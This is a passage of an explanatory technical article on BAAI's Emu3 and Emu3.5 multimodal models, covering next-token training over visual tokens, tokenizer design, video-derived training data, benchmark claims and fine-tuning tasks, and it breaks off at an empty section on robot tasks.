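# Emu3.5 and BAAI's later world models: how the Emu3 next-token approach was extended

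## Emu3 and next-token prediction for text, images and video

Emu3 is an AI model released in 2024 by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. It can take in and produce text, images and short videos, all using next-token prediction, the method behind language models such as ChatGPT. BAAI released a larger version, Emu3.5, in October 2025, and two more models, Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca, in June 2026. The stated purpose of these two models is to predict how a physical situation will change.

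### Tokens and the training loss

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across a very large amount of text. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to increase the probability of the token that actually came next.

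The mathematics is short. As Zhou, Yu, Babu and colleagues explain in *Transfusion* (2024), the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities, one for each token. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and that sum is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and adds more as that probability falls.

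The tokens in the formula don't have to stand for text. Applying it to images requires a second network, the visual tokenizer, which computes a list of numbers for each patch of an image and replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of visual tokens. The image becomes a sequence of token numbers, which a decoder can turn back into an image. The tokenizer described in *Emu3* (Wang, Zhang, Luo et al., 2024) has a codebook of 32,768 entries and turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, one for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each token takes 15 bits, so the tokens need about a hundredth of the space of the uncompressed image, but some detail is lost. For video, 4,096 tokens cover four consecutive frames of that size.

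Suppose a training sequence has only four tokens: the words "red" and "square", followed by visual tokens 417 and 902, which make up a very small picture of a red square. The probabilities below are invented.

| Position | Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss, −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text: "red" | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | text: "square" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | image: 417 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
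| 4 | image: 902 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The total loss is 8.29. If training raises the probability of token 417 from 0.02 to 0.20, the loss falls by 2.30, and the way to raise it is to pick up the connection between the word "red" and the visual tokens that depict red things. The fourth term depends on both words and also on the first patch, so it rewards patches that fit together. (A blind guess among all 32,768 visual tokens would cost 10.4 per token.)

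Wang and colleagues trained the model on sequences with the caption and picture in both orders. The model learns to draw from a description when the caption comes first, and to describe a picture when the picture comes first.

The trained model generates output one token at a time. It outputs probabilities for the next token, the software samples a token from these probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. This process, called autoregressive generation, is slow because a single image takes more than 4,000 sequential steps. Much of the later engineering on Emu3.5 aims to speed it up.

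### Diffusion models and image encoders

In 2024 the strongest systems for pictures did not work this way. They used one design for making images and another for understanding them.

For making images the standard tool was the diffusion model. Its training takes a real image, usually in compressed form, mixes random noise into it, and teaches a network to estimate the noise. The loss, which *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on image composition, gives in a slightly fuller form, is a squared error:

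$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy image at noise level $t$, $c$ the encoded prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and removes some of it from the whole image at each of several steps. It works with continuous values, so it needs no codebook, but it uses a separate text encoder to convert the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open image generator, works this way.

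Systems for understanding images joined a language model to an image encoder, most often CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The encoder turned an image into vectors, which the language model processed along with a question to produce a text answer. LLaVA-1.6, one such system, can describe images but not generate them.

BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, argues against this division of labour in an interview (Geopolitechs, *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*). He grants that a specialised design can work quite well on a single kind of problem, but objects that a system that needs a new architecture for each kind of data is not general. Next-token prediction, he says, applies to anything one can turn into tokens, including robot actions. He also makes the stronger claim that diffusion produces realistic surfaces without modelling the relations between the things in a scene. This claim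 is harder to accept as it stands, and BAAI itself has since moved towards diffusion. *Emu3.5* (Emu3.5 Team at BAAI, 2025) describes a diffusion-style adaptation for faster image generation, and optional diffusion decoders for sharper images and for video.

Transfusion had already trained a single network in 2024 with both losses, next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images. It was still unclear whether tokens alone could match specialist models. Chameleon, an earlier model that also used tokens for both text and images, gave reason for doubt. It scored 0.39 on GenEval, which tests whether a generated image contains the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt, while SDXL scored 0.55.

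### Emu3's design and its results in 2024

Emu3 has 8 billion parameters. Its architecture is close to that of Llama 2, an open language model, and the main change is a vocabulary large enough to include the visual tokens. Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch on text, images and video, without starting from an existing language model or CLIP. Each visual training example is one sequence: a caption, a plain-text note of the resolution (for video also the frame rate and duration), and then the visual tokens, with markers at the end of each row and frame. Since a picture contributes thousands of tokens and its caption far fewer, the team halved the loss on visual tokens to keep them from dominating. In the four-token example above, that would reduce the total loss from 8.29 to 5.64.

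Training began with text and images in sequences of up to 5,120 tokens, enough for one image and its caption. A second stage added video, with sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. This is long enough for the five-second clips that Emu3 generates, which have 120 frames and take about 123,000 tokens at 4,096 tokens per four frames.

The team then tuned the pretrained model separately for generation and understanding. For generation, they continued training on high-quality images and video, counting only the loss on visual tokens. They also applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each prompt, the model produced eight to ten images, three people rated them, and the best and worst became a pair. For understanding, they trained a version on questions and answers about images, ignoring the loss on visual tokens. The results below therefore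 come from separately tuned versions of one pretrained model.

The paper's main claim is that Emu3 beats three well-known specialist models: SDXL at generating images, LLaVA-1.6 at understanding them, and Open-Sora 1.2, an open diffusion model, at generating video. The detailed scores are closer than this claim suggests.

| Specialist | Test | Emu3 | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | GenEval, original prompts | 0.54 | 0.55 |
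| SDXL | GenEval, with Emu3's prompts rewritten | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| SDXL | DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts) | 80.6 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | Average of 12 benchmarks | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | VBench total | 81.0 | 79.8 |

Emu3's win over SDXL on GenEval, an image benchmark, depends on rewritten prompts. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4V expand the short test prompts, which is reasonable because Emu3 learned largely from long machine-written captions and does worse on short prompts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 also had its prompts rewritten, but SDXL did not, and on the original prompts Emu3 and SDXL are level. DPG-Bench is better evidence for Emu3 because its prompts are already long. People also preferred Emu3 to SDXL in the team's own comparison, which used 100 prompts with three voters each and placed Emu3 about level with DALL-E 3. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer diffusion model, scored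 0.74 on GenEval, ahead of Emu3.

Emu3 and LLaVA-1.6 are nearly tied, with averages in the table that differ by less than half a point. These averages are based on the individual scores listed in the paper. LLaVA-1.6 is ahead on eight of the twelve benchmarks, including MMMU (college-level questions) and MMBench (general visual skills), but Emu3 makes up the difference with large leads on reading text and charts in images. The near tie is significant because Emu3 started without a pretrained language model or a pretrained image encoder. LLaVA-1.6 used both, and many researchers had assumed that a competitive system needed them.

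The video result is the hardest to attribute to next-token prediction alone. Emu3 came fifth of fourteen systems on VBench, behind the commercial models Kling and Gen-3 and two others. It scored highest for amount of motion and lowest for depicting the human action in the prompt. Before scoring, Wang and colleagues passed the clips through two additional networks, one to stabilise them and one to raise the resolution. They built the stabiliser from a component of Stable Video Diffusion, a diffusion model. The paper does not show how much these two networks contributed to the score.

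Overall, the 2024 results suggest that Emu3 was about as good as the specialist models of the time, but not that it was better. That was still a strong result for a single design without pretrained parts, given Chameleon's earlier performance.

### What "world model" means

Emu3 can also continue a video. Given two seconds of footage as tokens, it predicts the tokens for the next two seconds, and the team repeated this to extend clips by eight seconds. The paper shows sample clips but does not report how often the predictions were right. It presents video continuation as one of several abilities, but by the time of the formal release, Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024) called Emu3 a "multimodal world model".

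In the sense relevant to BAAI's later work, a world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the core task as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. A robot could use such a model to predict the result of an action before performing it.

Usage is much looser than that. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object that share the name, from models of what an action will do to plain predictors of future video. The survey *World Models*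 (2026) proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast the results of actions and help with decisions, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic footage and may not allow any control. Chang (2026), in *What are AI 'world models'*, an explainer for the *South China Morning Post*, describes the term as one of the industry's hottest buzzwords.

Emu3 (2024) qualifies as a world model under Zhu's broad definition but mostly not under the narrower one. The Emu3 paper shows the model continuing videos but does not test whether it can predict what a given action would cause.

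In a June 2026 interview for the Chinese news site Ifeng, *对话智源王仲远* (Dong, 2026), BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, said that video generation is not the same as a world model. A video generator can produce a herd of flying pigs, he said, and a robot that relied on one might act as if it could run up walls. He said a world model should have physical correctness, a traceable link from action to effect, consistency over long periods and the ability to generalise. He also criticised four existing approaches, which respectively predict words, pixels, three-dimensional structure and compressed visual features. Yet in the same interview he called Emu3 a "native multimodal world model". Emu3 does not seem to meet his own criteria, because its evidence on prediction was generated video.

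### The order of the versions

The dates invite confusion, because the best-known publication about Emu3 appeared after its successor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | BAAI publishes the first Emu3 paper |
| 21 October 2024 | BAAI formally releases Emu3 |
| October 2025 | BAAI releases Emu3.5, with about four times as many parameters |
| 28 January 2026 | *Nature* publishes an article on Emu3 online |
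| June 2026 | BAAI presents Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca |

The *Nature* article is titled "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models". Liang's *Securities Times* report, *国产AI大模型密集上新*, gives the online date, which agrees with Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026), but Geopolitechs places the article in February. Huang says in the interview that the article reports work the team completed in 2024 on the initial version of Emu3. By his account, it also covers a version of Emu3 adapted to control a robot, which the September 2024 paper did not. The article's peer review therefore applies to the 2024 model and not to Emu3.5.

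Press coverage in February 2026 tended to present Emu3 and Emu3.5 together. Jin (2026), in *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙”*, a report for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, explains Emu3 through a word-chain game in which the model always guesses the next building block. Jin adds that Emu3.5, after training on many long videos, has moved from predicting the next token to predicting the next state, and has begun to learn the statistical regularities of how the world changes over time. This description is BAAI's own. The Emu3.5 Team still trained the model by next-token prediction with the same loss as before, though the wording can suggest a change of method. The "next state" is the next stretch of image and text in a sequence, which the model predicts one token at a time.

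BAAI's abstract calls Emu3.5 "comparable" to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google image model also known as Nano Banana, on image generation and editing. Any report that Emu3.5 surpasses Google's model at these tasks goes further than the abstract. The team claims superiority only in rendering text inside images and in tasks whose output alternates between pictures and text.

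## How Emu3.5 was scaled up: model, tokenizer and training data

Emu3.5 uses the same training loss as Emu3, including the halved weight on visual tokens, but BAAI changed most of the rest. The network has about four times as many parameters and starts from an existing language model. A new tokenizer uses a quarter as many tokens per image. More than half of the training data consists of long videos reduced to still frames and speech. BAAI made these changes together and published no experiments that separate their effects, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

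### The network and its Qwen3 starting point

Emu3.5 is a transformer, the standard network for language models. It converts each token into a list of 5,120 numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list using the lists for earlier tokens. Emu3.5 has 64 layers, up from 32 in Emu3. According to the technical report, *Emu3.5*, the layers hold 31.2 billion of the model's 34.1 billion parameters. The other 2.9 billion are in the embeddings, the tables that convert token numbers into lists and back.

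The embeddings are this large because the vocabulary has 282,926 entries, 151,854 for text and 131,072 for images. Each entry has 5,120 numbers in each of two tables, one for reading tokens in and one for scoring every possible next token, for a total of 2.9 billion. The text vocabulary is the same size as in Emu3, so all of the growth is in image tokens.

The most important change for interpreting the results is that the team initialized Emu3.5 from Qwen3, a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whereas Emu3 was trained from scratch. The report mentions this in one short sentence that doesn't specify which Qwen3 model the team used, but it was almost certainly the 32-billion-parameter version. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists that version with the same number of layers and attention heads as Emu3.5. Its model card, *Qwen3 32B GGUF*, gives 32.8 billion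 parameters in total and 31.2 billion without embeddings. Adding 131,072 visual tokens to the input and output embedding tables adds 1.3 billion parameters, which brings the total to 34.1 billion.

| | Emu3 | Qwen3-32B | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Attention heads (query / key-value) | 32 / 8 | 64 / 8 | 64 / 8 |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 32.8 billion | 34.1 billion |
| Visual tokens in the vocabulary | 32,768 | none | 131,072 |
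| Context length in tokens | 131,072 | 32,768 (128K with an extension) | 32,768 |
| Starting point | scratch | scratch | Qwen3 |

Emu3.5 appears to be Qwen3-32B with an added visual vocabulary and extensive further training. This is probably why the report's introduction calls it a "32B" model, while its configuration table gives 34.1 billion parameters. The larger number is right for the released model, since the *Emu3.5* repository takes up 68.2 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of 34.1 billion parameters. The report mentions "several design modifications" to the usual architecture, but the one it identifies as an addition, a stabilising step in attention called QK-Norm, was already in Qwen3.

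The Qwen team had trained its model on about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects. BAAI's pre-training added just under 14 trillion tokens. Since the two models are nearly the same size, roughly 70% of the computation used to pre-train Emu3.5's network was done before BAAI began training.

Starting from a pretrained language model is reasonable engineering, since a model that has already learned from text what a whisk is and how people use it has less to learn from a cooking video. But Emu3 was interesting partly because it roughly matched a specialist system without a pretrained language model, and Emu3.5 can't show whether that is possible. The abstract's phrase "pre-trained end-to-end" is accurate in the sense that one loss trains the whole transformer, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model learned everything from BAAI's data.

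The report gives no results on language benchmarks, so it is also unclear how much of Qwen3's language ability Emu3.5 retained. The first stage of training used a peak learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the parameters) ten times as high as Emu3's, and only a fifth of the data was pure text, though that much text may have been enough to preserve the ability.

### The visual tokenizer

Emu3's tokenizer produces one token for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Emu3.5's produces one for each block of 16 by 16, which covers four times the area. To compensate, BAAI made the codebook four times larger, so that each token can distinguish more kinds of block. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the arithmetic is:

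| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks along each side | 512 / 8 = 64 | 512 / 16 = 32 |
| Tokens per image | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 |
| Codebook entries | 32,768 = 2¹⁵ | 131,072 = 2¹⁷ |
| Bits per token | 15 | 17 |
| Bits per image | 61,440 | 17,408 |

The larger codebook makes up for only a small part of the difference. Having four times as many entries adds two bits per token, but each token covers four times the area, so an image gets a quarter as many tokens. Emu3.5 therefore has 28% as many bits per image as Emu3, about 1/360 of the uncompressed size. Image quality depends on how well the encoder selects information and the decoder fills in the rest. The tokenizer has 455 million parameters of its own for encoding and decoding.

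With 4,096 tokens, Emu3.5 can produce a 1024 × 1024 pixel image, while Emu3 could produce a 512 × 512 one. Using fewer tokens for a given resolution matters because the transformer's computation grows with the number of tokens.

Enlarging a codebook is difficult because most entries tend to fall out of use. The usual training method adjusts only the entries that were the closest match for some block. As the encoder changes, the other entries end up further from the vectors it produces (256 numbers per block in Emu3.5) and become even less likely to match. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization*, found that VQGAN, a standard tokenizer, used 44% of a codebook with 1,024 entries but only 5.9% of one with 16,384, so a codebook sixteen times larger had only about twice as many entries in use.

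BAAI adopted their remedy, Index Backpropagation Quantization (IBQ), which first compares the vector with every entry and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z^\top C_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z^\top C_j)}$$

Here $z$ is the vector for the block and $C_k$ is entry number $k$. The tokenizer still outputs the single entry with the highest probability. But when training works backwards from the reconstruction error, it treats the output as a mixture of all the entries, weighted by these probabilities. If three entries have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the older method would adjust only the first. IBQ moves all three towards the encoder's output, by amounts in the ratio 7:2:1, so no entry stays far from the encoder's outputs for long.

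When Shi and colleagues put this update rule into an otherwise unchanged tokenizer with 16,384 entries, the share of entries in use rose from 5.3% to 98%. The reconstruction error fell from 3.98 to 1.67 on rFID, which compares the overall statistics of original and reconstructed images. With a few further improvements and 262,144 entries, twice as many as in Emu3.5, 84% were in use and the error was 1.00. These tests used small images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. BAAI trained its tokenizer on a broader mix, with extra images of text and faces, and does not report how much of its codebook is in use.

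BAAI's second addition was a training target taken from SigLIP, a pretrained network much like CLIP. While the tokenizer learns to reconstruct an image, an intermediate output of its decoder must also resemble the features that SigLIP computes for that image. BAAI added this target because a tokenizer can preserve fine detail in codes that follow no pattern a transformer could easily learn, and then the pictures the transformer generates get worse even as the reconstructions improve. *GigaTok*, a study of larger visual tokenizers, traces this problem to an increasingly complex internal representation. In its experiments, aligning the tokenizer's features with those of a pretrained image encoder improved both reconstruction and generation. The same plausibly happened in Emu3.5, although BAAI did not publish a comparison without SigLIP.

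SigLIP influenced what Emu3.5's visual tokens encode, although Emu3.5 doesn't run SigLIP when it processes or generates images. The new model therefore builds on two pretrained networks, SigLIP and Qwen3.

To test the tokenizer, the team encoded and decoded images at 512 by 512 pixels and compared the results with those of six other tokenizers with the same block size. The clearest gain was in text. On average, 41.5% of the text in the images was still readable after decoding, against 29.3% for the next best tokenizer, VAR. For small text, the figures were 13.0% and 3.7%, so most small lettering is lost at this resolution before the image reaches the transformer. An optional diffusion-based decoder, which outputs twice the resolution, raises the 41.5% average to 51.1%.

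The other results are closer. The report also claims an advantage on faces, but VAR scored slightly higher on face similarity averaged over all sizes (0.24 against 0.22). On general images, Emu3.5 was only just ahead of the next best tokenizer (an rFID of 0.42 against 0.45). The report also describes the reconstruction quality as superior with only a quarter of Emu3's tokens. That may well be true, but the comparison omits Emu3's tokenizer, so readers can't check it.

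### From a video to a training sequence

Most of Emu3's training examples paired an image or short clip with a caption. For Emu3.5, BAAI wanted sequences that follow a process over minutes, so it used about 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes each, or roughly 790 years of footage. The videos came from open datasets, public websites and partner organisations, and cover subjects such as education, how-to, sports, gaming, travel and animation.

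The Emu3.5 data pipeline uses PySceneDetect to split each training video into scenes. It keeps only the middle frame of a short scene. If a scene is longer than a set number of seconds, which the Emu3.5 report does not give, the pipeline keeps frames at regular intervals. The team found that this preserves more of the essential content, with less repetition, than sampling the whole video evenly. Across the corpus, it yields 0.27 keyframes per second, or one every 3.7 seconds. A video of average length, about 6.5 minutes, is reduced from 11,700 frames (at 30 frames per second) to about 105.

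Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, transcribes the soundtrack and records a time for each word. Another program uses pauses and grammar to divide the transcript into sentences. The pipeline then sorts frames and sentences by time into one sequence, such as a picture of flour on a board, the words "make a well in the middle", and a picture of a hand in the flour. BAAI calls this interleaved data, and it doesn't require human-written captions.

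BAAI filtered out very short videos, low-resolution videos, and those that mostly showed a person talking to the camera, which presumably offer many near-identical frames. It also reduced the share of silent videos and balanced the languages. For the second stage of training, it filtered more strictly, using one model to score the sharpness of each frame, two others to find frames that were too similar to each other, and a language model to judge the quality of the transcript.

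The second stage also added machine-written text. Qwen3 divided each transcript into topics and summarised them, Qwen2.5-VL (a related model that can process images) wrote a detailed caption for each scene, and Qwen3 combined everything into a summary of the whole sample. For the cooking lesson, the training data would now include a description of the dough as well as the cook's words. These annotations match the text to the images much more closely, but they also pass on any mistakes the Qwen models make.

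The main advantage of the format is that each sequence can cover more video. Emu3 needed about 24,600 tokens for each second of video. At 512 by 512 pixels, Emu3.5 needs at most 1,024 tokens for each keyframe, or about 280 per second of the original video, plus a few for the speech. This is why its context could shrink from 131,072 tokens to 32,768. Emu3's context held about five seconds of continuous video, while Emu3.5's holds 32 keyframes, which span just under two minutes. An average video still fills more than three sequences, so the model never processes most videos whole.

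With nearly four seconds between frames, Emu3.5 loses detail about motion. It can learn that a ball of dough later becomes a flat sheet, but most of the rolling pin's movement happens between frames. (A separate diffusion-based decoder can fill in the frames between keyframes to produce a video.) Frames this far apart may give the right level of detail for cooking steps or the stages of a repair, but they are far too coarse for a robot that has to adjust its grip several times a second.

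The video data has another limitation for world modelling in the narrower sense of predicting the result of an action. Internet videos show what people did but do not record their actions separately, for example as joint angles or motor commands. Narration partly makes up for this, because a phrase like "now fold it in half" describes an action and the video then shows the result. It is unclear how often speech matches the picture this closely. Speakers sometimes describe things before or after they appear, or talk about something else, and according to the report, many samples have no speech tokens at all. Examples with explicit instructions and robot tasks come mainly from the later fine-tuning data.

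### The data mix and the two training stages

Interleaved video made up 55% of the data in both stages of pre-training. BAAI filled the rest with more conventional material.

| Type of data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved video frames and speech | 55% | 55% |
| Text only | 20% | 18% |
| Images with captions | 20% | 16% |
| Video clips with captions | 5% | 8% |
| Any-to-image (pictures and instructions in, one picture out) | 0% | 3% |
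| Training tokens | 10.3 trillion | 3.5 trillion |

The captioned data consists of about 500 million image-text pairs and 30 million video-text pairs. Most of the images and clips came from Emu3's training set, and Qwen2.5-VL rewrote the captions. BAAI also added images made by other open image generators to improve Emu3.5's output. For the video clips, it kept one frame per second and placed clips from the same video in their original order, which makes them similar to interleaved data. The text-only corpus has about 3 trillion tokens in English and Chinese. The 27 million any-to-image samples, which include image editing, appear only in the second stage.

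In the first stage, images had at most 1,024 tokens each, which corresponds to 512 by 512 pixels. The second stage allowed between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens per image, for a maximum of 1024 by 1024 pixels. It also used the stricter filtering and machine-written annotations described above, with a peak learning rate fifty times lower. Models are commonly trained this way, first learning broad regularities from a very large and somewhat messy corpus, then finishing on a smaller amount of better data. The higher resolution shortens the history the model can use, since only eight images of the largest size fit into the context.

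BAAI gives two different totals for the training data, "over 10 trillion" tokens in the abstract and about 13 trillion in the body of the report. The training recipe explains both. Each step processed 448 sequences of 32,768 tokens, or 14.7 million tokens:

$$448 \times 32{,}768 \times 700{,}000 \approx 10.3 \text{ trillion}$$

$$448 \times 32{,}768 \times 240{,}000 \approx 3.5 \text{ trillion}$$

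The first line is stage 1 and the second is stage 2, for a total of 13.8 trillion tokens. The number of useful tokens is probably a little lower because BAAI padded incomplete sequences in stage 2. This may be why the report's text lists "approximately 3 trillion" for that stage.

BAAI's model card for *Emu3.5* overstates the amount of interleaved video data when it describes over 10 trillion tokens from video frames and transcripts. If the percentages in the table refer to tokens, interleaved video accounts for 55% of 13.8 trillion, or 7.6 trillion. Adding captioned clips brings the total to about 8.4 trillion. Sampling 63 million videos at 0.27 keyframes per second would produce roughly 6.8 trillion visual tokens at the stage 1 resolution. The model therefore probably saw most of its video no more than once in the first stage, and BAAI was not yet short of data.

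Emu3.5 keeps Emu3's half weight on visual tokens in the loss, but these tokens still dominate the interleaved video data. Someone speaking at an ordinary pace says about nine words between one keyframe and the next, or perhaps a dozen tokens, while the frame takes up to 1,024. Visual tokens would then outnumber text tokens by something like 85 to 1, and halving their weight reduces this to about 43 to 1. Training on the interleaved videos is therefore mostly training to predict images, so most of the model's practice with language must come from the text-only data, the captions and the second-stage annotations.

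### The validation losses

During the first stage, the team regularly measured the loss on nine held-out datasets. Three match the main types of training data: captioned images with the loss measured only on the visual tokens, captioned images with the loss measured only on the text, and interleaved video. Three come from public benchmarks for mixed image and text tasks (ISG-Bench, OpenING and MMIE), with each question joined to its reference answer. The last three come from data that BAAI prepared for fine-tuning: illustrated stories, step-by-step visual instructions, and walks through virtual or real scenes.

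The loss fell steadily on all nine sets, which is good evidence that the training was stable and that the model was not just memorising its data. The last six are more interesting because the model had not yet trained on those tasks. The team describes them as out of distribution and concludes that generalisation gets stronger with more computation. However, these sets may still resemble the training data, even though the samples don't overlap. Instructional videos are a large category in the pre-training corpus, and BAAI built the stories and instructions from videos in much the same way, with keyframes and transcripts.

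A lower loss also does not necessarily mean that the model is better at predicting what happens next. To compute the loss, the model predicts each visual token from the correct earlier tokens, including those in the upper part of the same frame. Suppose one keyframe shows a raw egg above a pan and the next shows it fried. Once the model has been given the first patches of fried egg, it can get most of the remaining tokens right by continuing the texture. Only a small fraction of the frame's 1,024 tokens test whether it expected the egg to be fried, so the average loss could fall a long way through better textures alone.

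The report's introduction presents the curves as a finding about scale: as computation increases, the loss continues to fall. A scaling law would be much stronger evidence for this. To fit one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and look for a formula that describes all the results, typically of this form:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

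$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the experiments determine the other values. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because some of what happens in a video is unpredictable. Researchers can use the formula to predict a larger model's loss before training it, then check the prediction.

BAAI's curves come from a single run with one model size. Because $N$ is fixed, the first two terms merge into one constant, and the curves don't show whether a larger model would do better or whether the loss is already close to its floor. The effect of data is also hard to isolate, because the learning rate was lowered during the run, which usually reduces the loss by itself. There is also no run with less video or a different tokenizer to compare against. Other researchers have since fitted scaling laws for models trained on text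 and images together, but the evidence for Emu3.5 is limited to one 34-billion-parameter model that kept improving over 10 trillion tokens.

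## How Emu3.5 was tuned for particular uses

A pretrained model continues whatever sequence it receives. Given the sentence "How do I plant kale from seed?", Emu3.5 after pre-training alone might have produced an illustrated guide, more questions or the start of a gardening video, since any of these could follow such a sentence in the training data. BAAI therefore trained the model further, first with supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests with suitable responses. It then used reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own responses and made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

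### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to sequences that contain a request and a good response. BAAI had tuned separate versions of Emu3 for generating and understanding images. It tuned Emu3.5 as a single model on six groups of tasks, hoping that skills would carry over between them. For example, a model that learns to edit a photo without changing the person's face might also keep a character's face constant through a story. Such transfer is plausible, but BAAI published no comparison with separately tuned models.

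| Task group | Input | Output | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | Text, or text and an image | Text or one image | 29.7 | 20% |
| Any-to-image | Instruction and any number of images | One image | 56.2 | 37% |
| Visual narrative | Topic or story idea | Illustrated story | 10.1 | 7% |
| Visual guidance | "How to" question | Illustrated steps | 22.5 | 15% |
| World exploration | Description of a place, then optional directions | Successive views with text | 17.5 | 12% |
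| Embodied manipulation | Task for a robot and a starting image | Sub-instructions and keyframes | 14.1 | 9% |

The figures add up to 150.1 billion tokens. The text of *Emu3.5* gives the total as "150 billion samples", which must be a slip. Each of the two fine-tuning stages ran for 3,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per step, and the maximum sequence length was 16,384 tokens in the first stage and 32,768 in the second:

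$$3{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times (16{,}384 + 32{,}768) \approx 151 \text{ billion tokens}$$

This is about 1% of the amount used in pre-training. The second stage raised the resolution to 1024 pixels for any-to-image and 720 pixels for tasks that mix images and text. A 720-by-720-pixel image takes 2,025 tokens, so the context can hold at most 16 pictures of a story or a walk at that resolution.

### Single images, stories and instructions

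The general tasks are drawing a picture from a description, answering a text question, and answering a question about a picture. For example, if the model is shown a photo of a shop front and asked "When does this shop close?", it should reply with the time on the sign. BAAI used about 5 million selected pictures with descriptions, 8.9 million text instructions with responses, and 3.7 million questions about images. The text instructions and image questions are public.

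Any-to-image (X2I) covers image editing and other tasks, such as combining a photo of a dog and a photo of a beach into a picture of that dog on that beach. BAAI's team argues that existing editing datasets, including those made from the output of closed commercial models, are too limited in quality and variety to train a model that surpasses the closed ones. It therefore built much of its own data, partly from real video. Two frames of one clip may show the same person before and after turning around, so the input and the target are both real images. For other examples, the team used open models to alter real images or work on synthetic ones.

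A visual narrative alternates paragraphs and pictures, and can be a factual explanation or fiction. One published example answers "Explain how World War II ended" with five captioned pictures. Its text wrongly says General Jodl signed the German surrender in Reims on 8 May 1945, when he signed it on 7 May and it took effect the next day. BAAI made the 430,000 training stories from videos, using the same kind of scene splitting and speech recognition as in pre-training. One video often contains several stories. Existing models handled long mixtures of images and text poorly, so the team had Qwen2.5-VL caption each frame, then had Qwen3 find the story boundaries from the captions and the transcript. Qwen3 also checked that each story was complete.

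Visual guidance applies the same format to practical tasks. In one published example, the model receives a photo of a bottle and the question "How to pour water from this bottle?", and it produces two illustrated steps in which a person unscrews the cap and then pours. The 960,000 training samples come from videos on subjects such as cooking and handicrafts, and each has between two and ten steps. This task is closer to world modelling than storytelling is, because each picture should show how the step changes the objects in the previous picture.

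### World exploration

In world exploration, the model generates successive views of a place. In the user-led mode, each instruction produces one new view. A user might begin with "a mountain village in the snow" and then type "turn left" or "go through the gate". In the free-running mode, the model chooses the route itself and describes what comes into view. The difficult part in both modes is keeping the place consistent. For example, if the user turns left and then right again, a church that was there before should still be there.

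BAAI built the training data from two public video collections. *Sekai* (2025), which introduced the first, reports over 5,000 hours of first-person walking and drone video from more than 100 countries and regions. The second, OpenDV, is mostly driving videos. The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) gives its size as 2,059 hours, 1,747 of them from YouTube and the rest from public datasets. Some of the exploration material comes from game engines rather than real places.

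These videos don't come with instructions like "turn left". The driving paper *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes OpenDV's YouTube footage as having a single front camera and no metadata. BAAI's team therefore estimated the camera's path through each clip from the images, and used Qwen models to write matching user prompts and directions. Each clip became four training examples, covering each mode with and without a starting image.

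BAAI reports 200,000 exploration samples. Split among them, the 17.5 billion tokens average 87,500 per sample, nearly three times the context length. Either BAAI trained on these samples several times, or it counted the four versions of a clip as one sample.

This data provides some of what the pre-training videos lacked, since it pairs an explicit action with its visible result. However, the only action is moving the camera, which changes what is in view but not the scene itself. A model could become very good at predicting the results without learning what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table.

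### Robot tasks as instructions and keyframes

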